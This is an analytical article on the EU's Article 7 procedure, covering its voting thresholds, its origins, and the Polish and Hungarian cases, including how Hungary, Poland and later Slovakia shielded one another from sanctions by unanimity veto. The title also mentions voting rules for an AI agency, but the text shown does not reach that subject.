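# Unanimity and mutual shielding in the EU's Article 7 procedure, and voting rules for suspending members of an AI agency

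## How the Article 7 procedure works and where its voting rules came from

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) allows the European Union (EU) to suspend some of a member state's rights, including its right to vote on EU decisions, for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's founding values. Article 2 of the treaty lists those values, including democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. The member governments created the procedure in the Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, and added a preliminary warning stage in the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001.

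The EU has opened the procedure against two members and suspended neither. According to the civil-society group European Movement Ireland (2025), the case against Poland began in 2017 and ended in May 2024, after a new Polish government had taken steps and made commitments on the rule of law. The case against Hungary began in 2018 and was still open in December 2026. By then Hungary also had a new government, under Péter Magyar. Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for the European Parliament's final decision. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that Socialist members were asking for more reforms first.

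A voting rule is part of the explanation. Before the EU can suspend a member, the leaders of the other members must unanimously find that a breach exists, and Poland and Hungary each promised to veto such a finding against the other. The target state is the member under procedure, and a protecting state is a member that votes, or promises to vote, against action on the target. Mutual shielding occurs when possible targets protect one another.

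Four EU institutions take part. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and monitors whether members comply with them. Citizens directly elect the members of the European Parliament. The Council consists of national government ministers and adopts laws, usually jointly with the Parliament. The European Council is a separate body, in which the heads of state or government meet regularly.

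### The three decisions

The text of Article 7, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, provides for three decisions, each with its own majority.

Under Article 7(1) the Council may make a risk finding, which is a determination that there is a clear risk of a serious breach. One third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can propose one and must give reasons. The Council hears the target state, obtains the Parliament's consent and decides by a majority of four fifths of its members. It can also address recommendations to the target state by the same majority. A risk finding carries no penalty, and the Council must regularly check whether the grounds for it still hold. Kochenov (2017), in *Busting the myths nuclear*, a legal commentary on Article 7, sees the purpose of Article 7(1) as pushing a government into dialogue before a breach occurs.

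Article 7(2) moves the matter from ministers to heads of state or government. The European Council may determine, by unanimous vote, that a serious and persistent breach exists (the breach finding). One third of the member states or the Commission can propose this. The Parliament cannot propose it, but the European Council needs the Parliament's consent. The European Council must also first invite the target state to submit its observations. Kochenov takes "serious" to mean systemic, a breach that a country's own institutions can no longer put right. He therefore excludes Italy's record on media pluralism under Silvio Berlusconi and France's deportation of Roma under Nicolas Sarkozy, but includes Poland and Hungary.

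Once a breach has been found, Article 7(3) allows the Council to suspend "certain of the rights" that the target state has under the treaties. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires set shares of both member states and population. The only right the article names is the government's vote in the Council. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*, a guide for the public, also mentions votes in the European Council. Ministers must take account of the effects on people and companies. They do not need the Parliament's consent, and they can later change or lift the measures by the same majority. The target state's obligations stay in force throughout, so it would have to apply laws on which it had no vote.

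Only the breach finding therefore requires unanimity. Once national leaders have let that finding pass, ministers can suspend the member's vote even if several governments object. In practice the breach finding is the harder step, since a government that wants to protect the target state can block it with a single vote.

Kochenov stresses that these are three procedures and that the EU need not go through them in order. The European Council could make a breach finding without an earlier risk finding; the only requirement is that a breach finding must come before a suspension decision. He objected to the habit of calling Article 7 a "nuclear option", a phrase that the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, had used in 2012. The text supports his objection, because the procedure can begin with a hearing and recommendations. Kochenov also thought a four-fifths majority fairly easy to reach.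 He was writing in 2017, before anyone had triggered the article, and his judgement remains untested because the Council never put a risk finding on Poland or Hungary to a vote.

### Counting the votes among 27 members

The voting rules are in Article 354 of a second treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU, 2020). The article bars the target state from voting and excludes it when calculating the required fractions of member states. The EU has 27 members, so 26 vote.

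Four fifths of 26 is 20.8, which makes 21 votes for a risk finding. A third of 26 is 8.67, so nine states together can make a proposal. For the suspension decision, Article 354 refers to Article 238(3)(b), which in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) requires at least 72% of the participating members, with at least 65% of the population of those states. Since 72% of 26 is 18.72, the Council needs 19 states. (Article 238 also has a lower figure, 55% of participating members, for occasions when the Council acts on a proposal from the Commission. Suspension always falls under the higher one.)

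| Decision | Who may propose | Who decides | Votes needed out of 26 | Parliament's consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk finding, Article 7(1) | One third of members, Parliament or Commission | Council | 21 (four fifths) | Required |
| Breach finding, Article 7(2) | One third of members or Commission | European Council | None against (unanimity) | Required |
| Suspension decision, Article 7(3) | No outside proposal needed | Council | 19, with 65% of the participating population | Not required |

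The same figures determine the blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. Six states can stop a risk finding, and one state can stop a breach finding. Eight states can stop a suspension decision, or fewer if they hold more than 35% of the participating population.

Abstentions have opposite effects in the two bodies. Under Article 354, an abstention in the European Council does not prevent a breach finding, so unanimity requires only that none of the 26 other states votes against. A leader who would rather not condemn a neighbour can let the finding pass by abstaining, while a state that wants to protect the target must openly vote no. In the Council, a risk finding needs the votes of four fifths of the members, however many vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

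Whenever the Parliament acts under Article 7, it needs two thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must also amount to a majority of all its members. Two thirds would therefore not be enough if only half the members voted. A chart of the procedure by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) shows that both requirements apply at each point where the Parliament can act, whether it is proposing a risk finding itself or consenting to one that others have proposed.

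Under Article 354, the Council would continue adopting laws after a suspension and would calculate qualified majorities among the remaining members only, so the suspended state could not block anything by staying away.

### No expulsion, and little for judges to review

The EU has no power to expel a member. In *A Draft Commentary to Article 7 TEU*, Fekete traces this choice to the Reflection Group, the committee that in 1995 prepared the Amsterdam negotiations. A large majority of the group opposed expulsion because they thought suspension would have enough effect and did not want to endanger the idea that membership is irreversible. Fekete comments that a state without votes is functionally out of the Union for the time being. That overstates the effect a little, since a state that lost only its vote would keep its other rights and all its obligations.

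Under Article 269 TFEU, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can review an Article 7 decision only if the target state asks, and only on whether the institutions followed the procedure. The state has one month to apply, and the Court has one month to rule. Politicians decide whether a breach exists. Kochenov suggests that the Court might also examine how the institutions used their discretion, but Article 269 uses the word "solely" twice, which leaves little room for this.

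### From Amsterdam to Nice

The founding treaties had no such procedure, because their drafters presumed that every member would respect the common values. Kochenov dates the Commission's first thoughts about sanctions to 1978, when Greece, not long out of military rule, was preparing to join. The Parliament included a sanctions mechanism in its 1984 draft treaty, which never took effect. It would have given the Court of Justice the key role in establishing a breach.

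Interest revived in the 1990s, with the prospect of new members from central and eastern Europe. A candidate country had to satisfy existing members about its democracy and courts, but they had little leverage over it on these matters once it had joined. The worry was backsliding, in which a member retreats from the commitments it made in order to join. *Adding Bite to a Bark* (Sadurski, 2010) finds that the prospect of eastward enlargement played an important part at each main stage of Article 7's history.

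Most of the voting rules had been drafted by December 1996. Ireland then held the Council's rotating presidency and was in charge of the treaty talks. Its draft article appears in the Council of the EU's *Recueil de textes produits sous la présidence irlandaise de la CIG* (1997), a collection of the negotiating texts. Under the draft, the heads of state or government would determine a serious and persistent breach by unanimity, without counting the target state's vote. Ministers could then suspend rights by two thirds of the weighted votes, with at least ten states in favour. The EU had fifteen members at the time, so ten states were 71% of the fourteen voters, close to the present 72%.

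The draft let the Parliament propose a breach finding, but before signing, the governments replaced this right with a power of consent. The draft also bound ministers to lift the sanctions only once the leaders had agreed, again unanimously, that the breach had ended. Under the present text, a qualified majority of ministers can lift the sanctions, so no single government can keep them in place.

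None of this caused much debate. The Irish text records that some delegations saw no need for any treaty change on fundamental rights. According to Fekete, only four governments commented on the sanctions procedure during the negotiations, and only Austria and Italy made substantial contributions, including a joint text.

Austria was also the first country anyone thought of applying it to. In the election of October 1999, a few months after the Treaty of Amsterdam took effect, the far-right Freedom Party won 26.9% of the vote, according to Jankovský (2024), in *Reviving 'the Dead Provision'*. In January 2000 it began coalition talks with the centre-right People's Party. On 31 January the other fourteen governments announced measures they would impose on Austria if the coalition took office, a response that Merlingen, Mudde and Sedelmeier (2000), in *Constitutional Politics and the 'Embedded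 Acquis Communautaire'*, describe as unprecedented in the history of European integration. The coalition took office on 4 February, and the fourteen reduced their bilateral relations with Austria to a technical level.

The other member states took these measures against Austria as individual states, outside the EU treaties. Article 7 then covered only a serious and persistent breach, which a newly sworn-in government could hardly have committed. Kochenov regards the measures as illegal and notes that no EU institution ever accused Austria of violating the Union's values.

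The fourteen then needed a way to end the sanctions. At the request of the Portuguese prime minister, António Guterres, the president of the European Court of Human Rights appointed three experts to report on Austria, whom the press called the wise men: Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland; Jochen Frowein, a German professor of law; and Marcelino Oreja, a former foreign minister of Spain. They delivered their report to the French president, Jacques Chirac, on 8 September 2000. Agence Europe's *In the report handed to President Chirac, the three Wise Men say* (2000) gave its main point as being that keeping up the sanctions would be counterproductive. Four days later the fourteen lifted them. Kochenov writes that the wise men concluded there had never been a good reason for the sanctions, which is a stronger claim than the news report's. In Fekete's summary, which falls between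 the two, the wise men found that Austrian law met European standards on minorities, refugees and immigrants, and recommended ending the measures.

Agence Europe's *Lifting of sanctions against Vienna raises generally positive reaction, but also criticisms* (2000) reported that the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, wanted the treaty improved so that nothing like the affair would happen again. The wise men had proposed a procedure for prevention and monitoring, and the Parliament supported a revision. The governments therefore added the risk finding in the Treaty of Nice. It gave the EU a lawful way to respond to a government that looked dangerous but had not yet done much. The accused state would get a hearing, and the finding carried no sanctions. The governments set its threshold at four fifths and kept unanimity for the breach finding.

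Kochenov thinks the affair also did lasting harm, because EU officials later cited Austria as a warning about the heavy consequences of using Article 7, even though nobody had used it.

### Why governments chose unanimity

The Irish draft came with no stated reason for the unanimity rule. The reasons must be inferred from the article's design and from what diplomats and lawyers said later, so they are less certain than the text itself.

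One reason for the strict voting rules was fear that governments would use the procedure for political ends. Article 7 reaches further than almost anything else in the treaties. The Commission explained in 2003, in a passage Kochenov quotes, that it covers breaches in areas of purely national jurisdiction as well as those where EU law applies. A government that signed up therefore exposed its constitution, courts and press laws to the judgement of other politicians, some of whom might dislike its party or want something from it in an unrelated negotiation. The values Article 7 protects are also broadly worded. Kochenov finds it logical that the procedure should make over-policing them extremely difficult, and he takes this to be the purpose of the high thresholds in Article 7(2).

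The Court's limited role makes this concern easier to understand. The Parliament's 1984 draft would have put the main question to judges, who could have thrown out a politically motivated case. The Amsterdam negotiators gave that question to heads of government and allowed no appeal on the substance. The voting threshold then became the main protection left for a wrongly accused state, so it is not surprising that the governments required unanimity.

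Equality between states also mattered. The negotiators had new members in mind, but they wrote a procedure that applies to every member on the same terms. Kochenov contrasts it with the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, a later monitoring system that applied only to Bulgaria and Romania. Unanimity fits this principle because it gives the smallest member the same power over a breach finding as the largest. The weighted votes of 1996 gave a few big states far more power, as today's population test does. The governments accepted weighted voting for choosing the penalty, once a breach had been established, but not for the finding itself.

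The sanction was also severe. *The Use of Article 7 as a Protection Tool* (Painot, 2024) calls the loss of a Council vote "symbolically powerful, even humiliating", and the practical effect is just as serious, because the country must keep obeying rules made without it. The negotiators do not seem to have expected to impose the sanction. Jankovský cites several diplomats from the Amsterdam talks who later described the procedure as a deterrent, partly because it was so political and partly because they thought the situation it was meant for was highly unlikely to arise. If the negotiators did not expect to use the procedure, they had little reason to worry that its threshold was too high. The diplomats gave these accounts long after the talks, and the fact that the sanction had not been used may have influenced them, but the accounts fit the lack of interest that most governments showed in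 1996.

Requiring unanimity would not have prevented politicised use in the Austrian affair, because all fourteen of the other governments joined in the action against Austria. Austria's protection under Article 7 would have come from the definition of a breach and the need for the Parliament's consent. Unanimity protects a state only if it has an ally among the other governments, but one reliable ally is enough, however strong the case against the state.

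The drafters saw part of this problem, since they took away the target state's own vote. They made no such provision for a second member that was itself a possible target. That member would keep its vote, and so its veto, at least until the EU opened a case against it too. Even then, the wording of Article 354 does not clearly bar it from voting on another state's case.

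## Poland, 2017 to 2024: a procedure that ended with a change of government

The Polish case began as a dispute over who chooses judges. Law and Justice, a nationalist conservative party, won the parliamentary election of October 2015, a few months after its candidate, Andrzej Duda, became president. Over the next two years its majority passed more than 13 laws on the courts and prosecutors, according to the European Commission's *Reasoned Proposal in Accordance with Article 7(1)* (2017), which opened the procedure.

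### What Law and Justice did to the courts

The party turned first to the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether Polish laws are constitutional. Shortly before the election, the outgoing Sejm, the lower house of parliament, had chosen five judges for the Tribunal, three for seats that fell vacant during that Sejm's term and two for seats that would fall vacant in the next. The new Sejm annulled all five choices and picked five judges of its own. In December 2015 the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had been entitled to fill the first three seats but not the other two.

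Both majorities had therefore overreached, and Polish ministers later stressed this in Brussels. But Duda did not swear in the three lawfully chosen judges, and their rivals took the seats a year later. The government also refused to publish several of the Tribunal's judgments, which kept them from taking legal effect. It argued that the judges had sat without the quorum required by a new law, although the main judgment had struck down that law. In December 2016 Julia Przyłębska, a judge elected by the new Sejm, became the Tribunal's president. Of the 14 judges at the meeting that nominated her, only six voted, and three of those six held their seats unlawfully.

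A law of December 2017 lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for those already serving. By the court's own figures, this could remove 31 of its 83 judges. Judges who wanted to stay could ask the president of Poland, but the law set no criteria or deadline for the decision and allowed no appeal. The law also created an "extraordinary appeal", which could reopen final judgments up to 20 years old.

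The third body was the National Council for the Judiciary, which recommends candidates for judgeships and has a constitutional duty to protect judges' independence. A companion law ended the terms of the council's judge-members early and let the Sejm, rather than other judges, choose their successors. The Commission objected most strongly to the laws' combined effect, because one emptied seats on the Supreme Court and the other gave politicians more say over who filled them.

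### Two years of dialogue

Before turning to Article 7, the Commission used its Rule of Law Framework, a procedure it had created in 2014 to settle such disputes by discussion. Under it, the Commission sends the government an opinion, then a recommendation with a deadline, and then checks what the government has done.

The Commission opened this dialogue with Poland on 13 January 2016 and adopted its opinion that June. It issued recommendations in July 2016, December 2016 and July 2017, with deadlines of three months, two months and one month. The two sides exchanged more than 25 letters. The Polish government disagreed with each recommendation and announced no new measures. Meanwhile, control of the Tribunal changed. The Framework carried no penalty, so Poland lost little by letting a deadline pass.

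The dispute escalated in July 2017, when members of the Sejm proposed to retire every Supreme Court judge except those the justice minister chose to keep. On 24 July Duda announced that he was sending that law and the law on the judicial council back to the Sejm. Two days later the Commission still warned that it was ready to trigger Article 7(1) immediately if Poland dismissed the judges or forced them out. In September Duda submitted his own versions of both laws, and the Senate approved them on 15 December 2017. Five days later the Commission asked the Council to find that there was a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law in Poland.

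It gave two grounds. Poland no longer had an independent and legitimate body to review its laws, and the new legislation on judges greatly increased the threat to the courts' independence. The Commission wanted the Council to recommend five actions, to be completed within three months:

- restore the Tribunal's lawful membership and leadership
- publish the Tribunal's judgments and carry them out
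- amend the laws on the courts and the judicial council
- prepare any further reform with judges and with the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law
- stop making public statements that undermined the courts

On the same day, the European Commission adopted a fourth recommendation under the Framework. In remarks published by the Commission, Frans Timmermans, the vice-president in charge of the file, presented the measures as linked. The Commission would reconsider its proposal if Poland complied within three months.

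A risk finding looked likely. When ministers discussed Poland in May 2017, a very large majority of member states supported the Commission's efforts. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, considered a formal warning from the Council almost guaranteed. It expected the real contest to come later, over whether the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the European People's Party could turn Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, against Poland.

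### Hungary's promise to veto

By then, Orbán had been promising for almost two years to block any sanctions. He first made the promise in a radio interview in early January 2016, days before the Commission opened its dialogue. He pointed out that sanctions required unanimity and said Hungary would never support them, as reported in cep's *Orban says Hungary would veto any EU sanctions against Poland*.

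Orbán repeated the promise in July 2017, at the height of the quarrel over the Supreme Court. In a speech published by the Hungarian Government (2017), he called Timmermans an inquisitor and promised that Hungary would use every legal mechanism the EU offered to help the Poles. In November, Hungary's deputy prime minister, Zsolt Semjén, said that Hungary would block the use of Article 7, according to XpatLoop's *Deputy PM* (2017). He called the Commission's proposal "unprecedented and astounding" on the day it appeared, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Deputy PM rejects Brussels attack on Poland* (2017).

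Two days later, on 22 December, Orbán gave his fullest account of the policy on Hungarian radio (transcript in Hungarian Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán on Kossuth Radio’s “180 Minutes” programme*, 2017). He said there was no point in starting a procedure against Poland, because Hungary would be "an insurmountable obstacle". He mentioned friendship and justice, but he based his case mainly on Hungary's national interest, arguing that without Poland the central European governments would carry too little weight in the EU. In the July speech he had hinted at another reason, saying that the EU's inquisitors lacked the energy to pursue two countries at once and had moved on from Hungary to Poland.

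Orbán therefore already saw Hungary as a possible target nine months before the Parliament opened a case against it. According to XpatLoop, Tibor Szanyi, a Hungarian Socialist member of the European Parliament, said in November 2017 that the Hungarian and Polish governments had each promised to veto sanctions against the other. Once both countries faced Article 7 proceedings, their foreign ministers renewed the arrangement in person, according to the Hungarian Government's *Hungary will not vote through any sanctions against Poland*.

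It is harder to say how far this changed the Commission's plans. The day before Orbán's first promise, according to cep, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker already saw little prospect of invoking Article 7, so the promise cannot have caused his pessimism. By November 2016 he was citing the veto himself. *The EU and Poland* (2016), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, quotes him as telling a Belgian newspaper that some member states were already refusing to use the sanctions. The article took this to mean that he had given up.

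The Commission eventually acted, but it asked only for the decision that Hungary could not block alone. The EU then had 28 members, so 27 would have voted on Poland, and six would have been needed to block a risk finding. The Commission accurately presented its proposal as "a new phase of dialogue", this time with the Council and the Parliament involved. It could credibly offer little more while Hungary stood ready to veto a breach finding. A warning has less force when the government receiving it knows that no penalty can follow.

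### Six hearings and no vote

In June 2018 the member states' ambassadors in Brussels agreed how the Council would hear Poland. The agreed note, the Council of the EU's *Rule of Law in Poland / Article 7(1) TEU Reasoned Proposal* (2018), has the same title as the reports of that year's hearings. It calls a hearing "essentially, a peer review exercise". Each government could ask up to two questions of at most two minutes each, and Poland could answer for as long as it liked. The country chairing the meeting would then announce the next steps without assessing the substance.

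| Hearing | Main subject | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 June 2018 | Supreme Court judges due to retire a week later | Council to return to the matter |
| 18 September 2018 | Whether Poland would obey a ruling on those retirements | Council to return to the matter |
| 11 December 2018 | Return of the retired judges to work | Case stays open |
| 22 June 2021 | Discipline of judges, and the primacy of EU law | Case stays open |
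| 22 February 2022 | Planned reform of the Supreme Court's disciplinary chamber | No finding |
| 30 May 2023 | Judicial independence and media freedom | No finding |

The first hearing lasted about three hours, including a one-hour slide presentation by the Polish delegation. The delegation had asked for a postponement because the meeting was running more than three hours late. According to the Council of the EU's report, it defended Poland mostly by comparison, saying that parliaments in other countries also elected constitutional judges and that the new retirement age matched everyone else's. It also said that Poland had made 25 changes to meet the Commission's wishes, changes the Commission had dismissed as cosmetic. When Denmark asked whether the aim was to remove judges with a communist past, the delegation said the reasons were efficiency and an equal retirement age, and called the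 removal of those judges a positive side effect.

By September the Commission had opened a separate infringement case, the ordinary legal action it can bring when a member breaks EU law. According to the Council of the EU's report, Luxembourg, Germany, Denmark and France each asked what Poland would do if the Court of Justice ruled against it. The Polish delegation gave none of them a direct answer. By December the Court had ordered Poland to reinstate the judges while the case continued. That month the delegation told ministers, according to the Council's report, that the retirement age for those judges was going back to 70.

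Ministers did not hold another hearing until June 2021, two and a half years later. The Council of the EU's *Rule of Law in Poland* (2021) recorded new complaints that a law of December 2019 had created further disciplinary offences for judges, and that the Supreme Court's disciplinary chamber was still hearing some cases despite an order from the Court of Justice. The fifth hearing was meant to update ministers, according to the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council, 22 February 2022* (2022). Agence Europe's *Poland urged by EU ministers to implement its plan* reported that they spent two hours on the planned reform of the disciplinary chamber. Agence Europe listed both media freedom and the courts as subjects of the May 2023 hearing. Wahl's *Poland*, a chronology for the legal journal eucrim, also describes a meeting in November 2023 as a hearing.

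In the four hearings with published lists of speakers, 16 governments questioned Poland or commented. Only two of them, Cyprus and Estonia, had joined the EU in 2004 or later. Hungary did not speak in any of the question rounds. Open criticism came overwhelmingly from the older members, but governments might have kept quiet for many reasons, so their silence does not show how they would have voted.

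The Council never voted on a risk finding. The published reports all end with the chair's remark that the matter would continue. Apelblat reported in *Council meeting without decison on the rule of law in Poland* that the first hearing had produced no decisions, as expected, and Agence Europe reported the same of the third in *Article 7 procedure against Poland, set to continue after a further hearing*. The Parliament's consent to a finding never came up for decision either. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, still lists the file as in its preparatory phase. In 2024 the Commission withdrew its proposal, which it could not have done if the Council had adopted it.

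### The election and the withdrawal

Law and Justice came first in the election of October 2023 but lost its majority. In December Donald Tusk, a former president of the European Council, formed a government from a coalition that had promised to repair relations with the EU. On 20 February 2024 his justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented the Council with an action plan covering the issues the Commission had raised in 2017. Wahl describes the plan as ambitious.

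On 6 May 2024 the Commission announced that it no longer saw a clear risk of a serious breach. European Interest's *The Commission ends rule of law proceedings against Poland after six years* reports its reasons. Poland had acknowledged that there was a problem, had a clear programme and had taken "the first concrete steps" to carry it out. It had also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. Ministers discussed the planned withdrawal later that month and, according to UNN's *The European Commission closed the procedure against Poland*, supported it. The Commission formally withdrew its proposal on 29 May, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission formally withdraws reasoned proposal that triggered Article 7 procedure* (2024). The Commission said in *Commission intends to close Article 7(1) TEU procedure for Poland* that it would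 continue to monitor Poland through its annual rule of law report.

### What Poland had changed by May 2024

Much of what Tusk's government had delivered by then, such as joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, accepting the primacy of EU law and ending attacks on judges, did not require new legislation. The central reforms did, and new laws needed the president's signature. President Duda, who was in office until August 2025, could veto a bill or send it to the Constitutional Tribunal, whose membership was in dispute. Overriding a veto took a three-fifths majority in the Sejm, which the coalition did not have. Duda had used the same veto in 2017 to delay Law and Justice's own court laws.

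The first of the five actions the Commission had asked for was still not done in May 2024. Przyłębska still presided over the Tribunal, which still included judges the Commission considered unlawfully appointed. The previous government had published the missing judgments in 2018, each with a note that the Tribunal had breached its procedure. It had also restored the Supreme Court's retirement age for the judges affected. But the Sejm's nominees still held the judges' seats on the judicial council, and no law in force let judges fill those seats themselves again.

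In *European Commission Prematurely Ends Rule of Law Scrutiny of Poland* (2024), Human Rights Watch objected to the closure because the government had not carried out all the reforms needed. In its statement *Rule of law in Poland* (2024), the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) also argued that closing the case early could weaken the reforms and did not meet the EU's own requirements. According to UNN, the Commission acknowledged that Poland had not yet made all the changes.

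The disagreement is about whether a "clear risk" depends on a government's intentions or on the state of the country's institutions. Judged by intentions, the risk fell sharply when Tusk took office, and keeping the case open would have punished his ministers for Duda's vetoes. The critics' case rests on the institutions, which had changed little, and the Commission's own 2017 proposal supports them. It argued that nobody could guarantee the constitutionality of Polish laws while the Tribunal was improperly composed, and the Tribunal was still improperly composed in May 2024. A later government hostile to the courts could use the same Tribunal, and the Commission would have to start again with a new proposal.

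### Whether the procedure worked

The best evidence that the procedure influenced Poland is that it amended several laws in April and May 2018, within months of the Commission's proposal, after conceding almost nothing in two years of letters. It narrowed the extraordinary appeal and gave courts and the judicial council a way to block the dismissal of court presidents. It also moved the power to extend judges' careers from the justice minister to the judicial council, though the council's new composition was itself one of the Commission's complaints. The biggest reversal, on the Supreme Court's retirement age, came after an order from the Court of Justice. The Polish delegation described this reversal to ministers as a compromise reached through dialogue, then conceded under questioning that the order had obliged Poland to act.

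The situation in Poland worsened after 2018. In February 2022, civil society groups told ministers that respect for EU values there had declined steadily since the hearing of June 2021 (Amnesty International, *Joint NGO letter to EU Ministers on rule of law*). In its 2022 resolution *Ongoing hearings under Article 7(1) TEU regarding Poland and Hungary*, the European Parliament deplored that the hearings had brought no improvement in either country. It passed the resolution by 426 votes to 133, according to Parltrack.

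An election ended the case, and there is no good evidence that the hearings influenced how Poles voted. The Court of Justice had also imposed fines, and the EU had withheld money. FOX 41 Yakima's *EU to drop rule of law proceedings against Poland* reported that in February 2024 the Commission approved the release of up to €137 billion. The fines and withheld money gave a new government strong reasons to cooperate, with or without Article 7. The procedure probably helped in a smaller way, by keeping a public list of complaints that Bodnar could answer point by point.

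The Commission had asked for results within three months, but the case took six years and five months. Orbán never had to use his veto, because nobody asked the European Council to determine whether there was a breach.

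## Hungary, 2018 to 2026: protected first by Poland, then by Slovakia

The European Parliament began the Hungarian case by using its own right to ask the Council for a risk finding. The Commission had opened the case against Poland but did not propose one against Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010. Because the Parliament made the proposal, it also has the main say in ending the case.

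### The Sargentini report and a disputed majority

Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, wrote the report behind the proposal. She accused Orbán's government of posing a "systemic threat" to the EU's fundamental principles, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*. Her complaints covered twelve areas (Council of the EU, 2025): the constitution and elections, the judiciary, corruption, privacy, freedom of expression, academic freedom, freedom of religion, freedom of association, equal treatment, the rights of minorities such as Roma and Jews, the rights of migrants and refugees, and economic and social rights.

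The Commission had given only two grounds against Poland, both about courts and judges. The case against Hungary was so broad that no single reform could answer it. But its breadth also made it hard to say when Hungary would have done enough, which became a practical problem in 2026.

On 12 September 2018 the Parliament adopted the proposal by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. The treaty requires two thirds of the "votes cast", so the result depended on whether abstentions counted.

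| Counting method | Total counted | Needed for two thirds | Share in favour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstentions left out | 645 | 430 | 69.5% | Passes by 18 votes |
| Abstentions counted | 693 | 462 | 64.6% | Fails by 14 votes |

The Parliament left the abstentions out of the count and declared the proposal adopted. The proposal also met the treaty's other condition, a majority of all members, with 448 votes in a Parliament that then had 751 seats. If 28 of the 48 abstainers had voted no, the share in favour would have dropped just below two thirds and the proposal would have failed.

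### The Court's ruling on abstentions

Hungary asked the Court of Justice in October 2018 to annul the vote. The Court dismissed the action on 3 June 2021 (case C-650/18).

The Court first had to decide whether it could hear the case. The Parliament argued that it could not, because Article 269 TFEU restricts the Court's role in Article 7 cases. The Court ruled that Article 269 covers only decisions of the Council and the European Council. A proposal by the Parliament therefore fell under the ordinary rules on judicial review if it had legal effects of its own.

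The Court found such an effect in asylum law. Under a protocol to the treaties, member states regard one another as safe countries and normally do not examine asylum claims from one another's citizens. Once the Article 7(1) procedure begins against a member, the other states may examine claims from its citizens. The vote therefore changed Hungary's legal position immediately, whatever the Council did later.

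Hungary argued from the Parliament's rules of procedure that abstentions should have been counted. The rules leave abstentions out except where the treaties lay down a specific majority, and Hungary pointed out that the treaties do so for Article 7. The Court answered that the treaties do not define "votes cast", so the words have their ordinary meaning, which excludes abstentions because a member who abstains declines to take a position for or against. Abstentions still matter for the second condition, a majority of all members, because an abstaining member does not count towards it. The Court also noted that the Parliament had told its members before the vote how it would treat abstentions, so those who abstained knew the effect.

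The reasoning is persuasive on the wording, because it would be odd for a treaty to set one threshold by votes cast and another by total membership if both were meant to count people who had not voted either way. The ruling also governs any later Article 7 vote in the Parliament, and this began to matter in 2026 for a Hungarian government that wanted the case closed.

### Poland's promise and the first six hearings

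On the day of the Parliament's vote, Poland's foreign ministry announced that Poland would vote against any sanctions on Hungary. For more than two and a half years, Orbán had been promising to do the same for Poland.

While both cases stayed open, Poland and Hungary each had a selfish reason to keep its promise to protect the other, so neither had to trust the other's friendship. If Poland had let a breach finding against Hungary pass, ministers could have suspended Hungary's votes, and Poland would have lost Hungary's protection.

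The Council did not hold its first hearing on Hungary until September 2019, a year after the Parliament's vote. Earlier that year, France and Germany had pressed for a hearing after the spring European elections, according to Agence Europe's *Several countries want a formal hearing for Hungary on Article 7 procedure*. They wanted Hungary to explain how it would keep the Central European University, a private university founded by the financier George Soros, teaching in Budapest.

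The Council of the EU's *Hodnoty Únie* (2025), a note preparing a later hearing, gives the dates of the first seven:

- 16 September and 10 December 2019
- 22 June 2021
- 23 May and 18 November 2022
- 30 May 2023
- 25 June 2024

Law and Justice governed Poland during the first six hearings. Under rules that the Council approved in July 2019, the member states' ambassadors chose each hearing's subjects from those in the Parliament's proposal. For the fourth hearing, in May 2022, they chose all of them, as Agence Europe's *Hearing on respect of Rule of law in Hungary* reported beforehand. That hearing lasted about two and a half hours, according to the Council of the EU's *Values of the Union* (2022). This left about twelve minutes for each of the proposal's twelve areas, including Hungary's answers.

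Few people involved expected much from the format. One diplomat told Agence Europe before the May 2022 hearing that the deterioration in Hungary had been constant. Others defended the hearings as a way to keep up political pressure, and one thought Hungarian citizens might see them as a sign of solidarity. Mikuláš Bek, the Czech minister about to take over the chair, called the hearings so far "long monologues" and said the process needed a review, according to Agence Europe's *Hungary's fourth hearing was slightly more constructive but no significant change*. Hungary's fifth hearing, held under his chairmanship that November, took the same general form.

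### How Slovakia took over

Poland stopped protecting Hungary in December 2023, when Donald Tusk's government replaced Law and Justice's. Poland remained under Article 7 until May 2024, but Tusk wanted to end that case by cooperating with the Commission, so he no longer needed Orbán's veto.

Hungary soon had another declared protector. Robert Fico, who had returned as prime minister of Slovakia in October 2023, promised in January 2024 that no country would face punishment for defending its sovereignty as long as he was prime minister. Zsiros (2025) reported this promise in *No majority among EU countries to sanction Hungary over rule of law* and took it to mean that Slovakia would block any attempt to punish Hungary. Hungary needed only one protector, so its position was as safe as before.

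Slovakia's example shows that a state need not be under Article 7 itself to protect another. Nobody had opened a case against Slovakia, and Fico was not repaying Orbán for the kind of protection Orbán had given Poland. He received nothing in return that he could use immediately.

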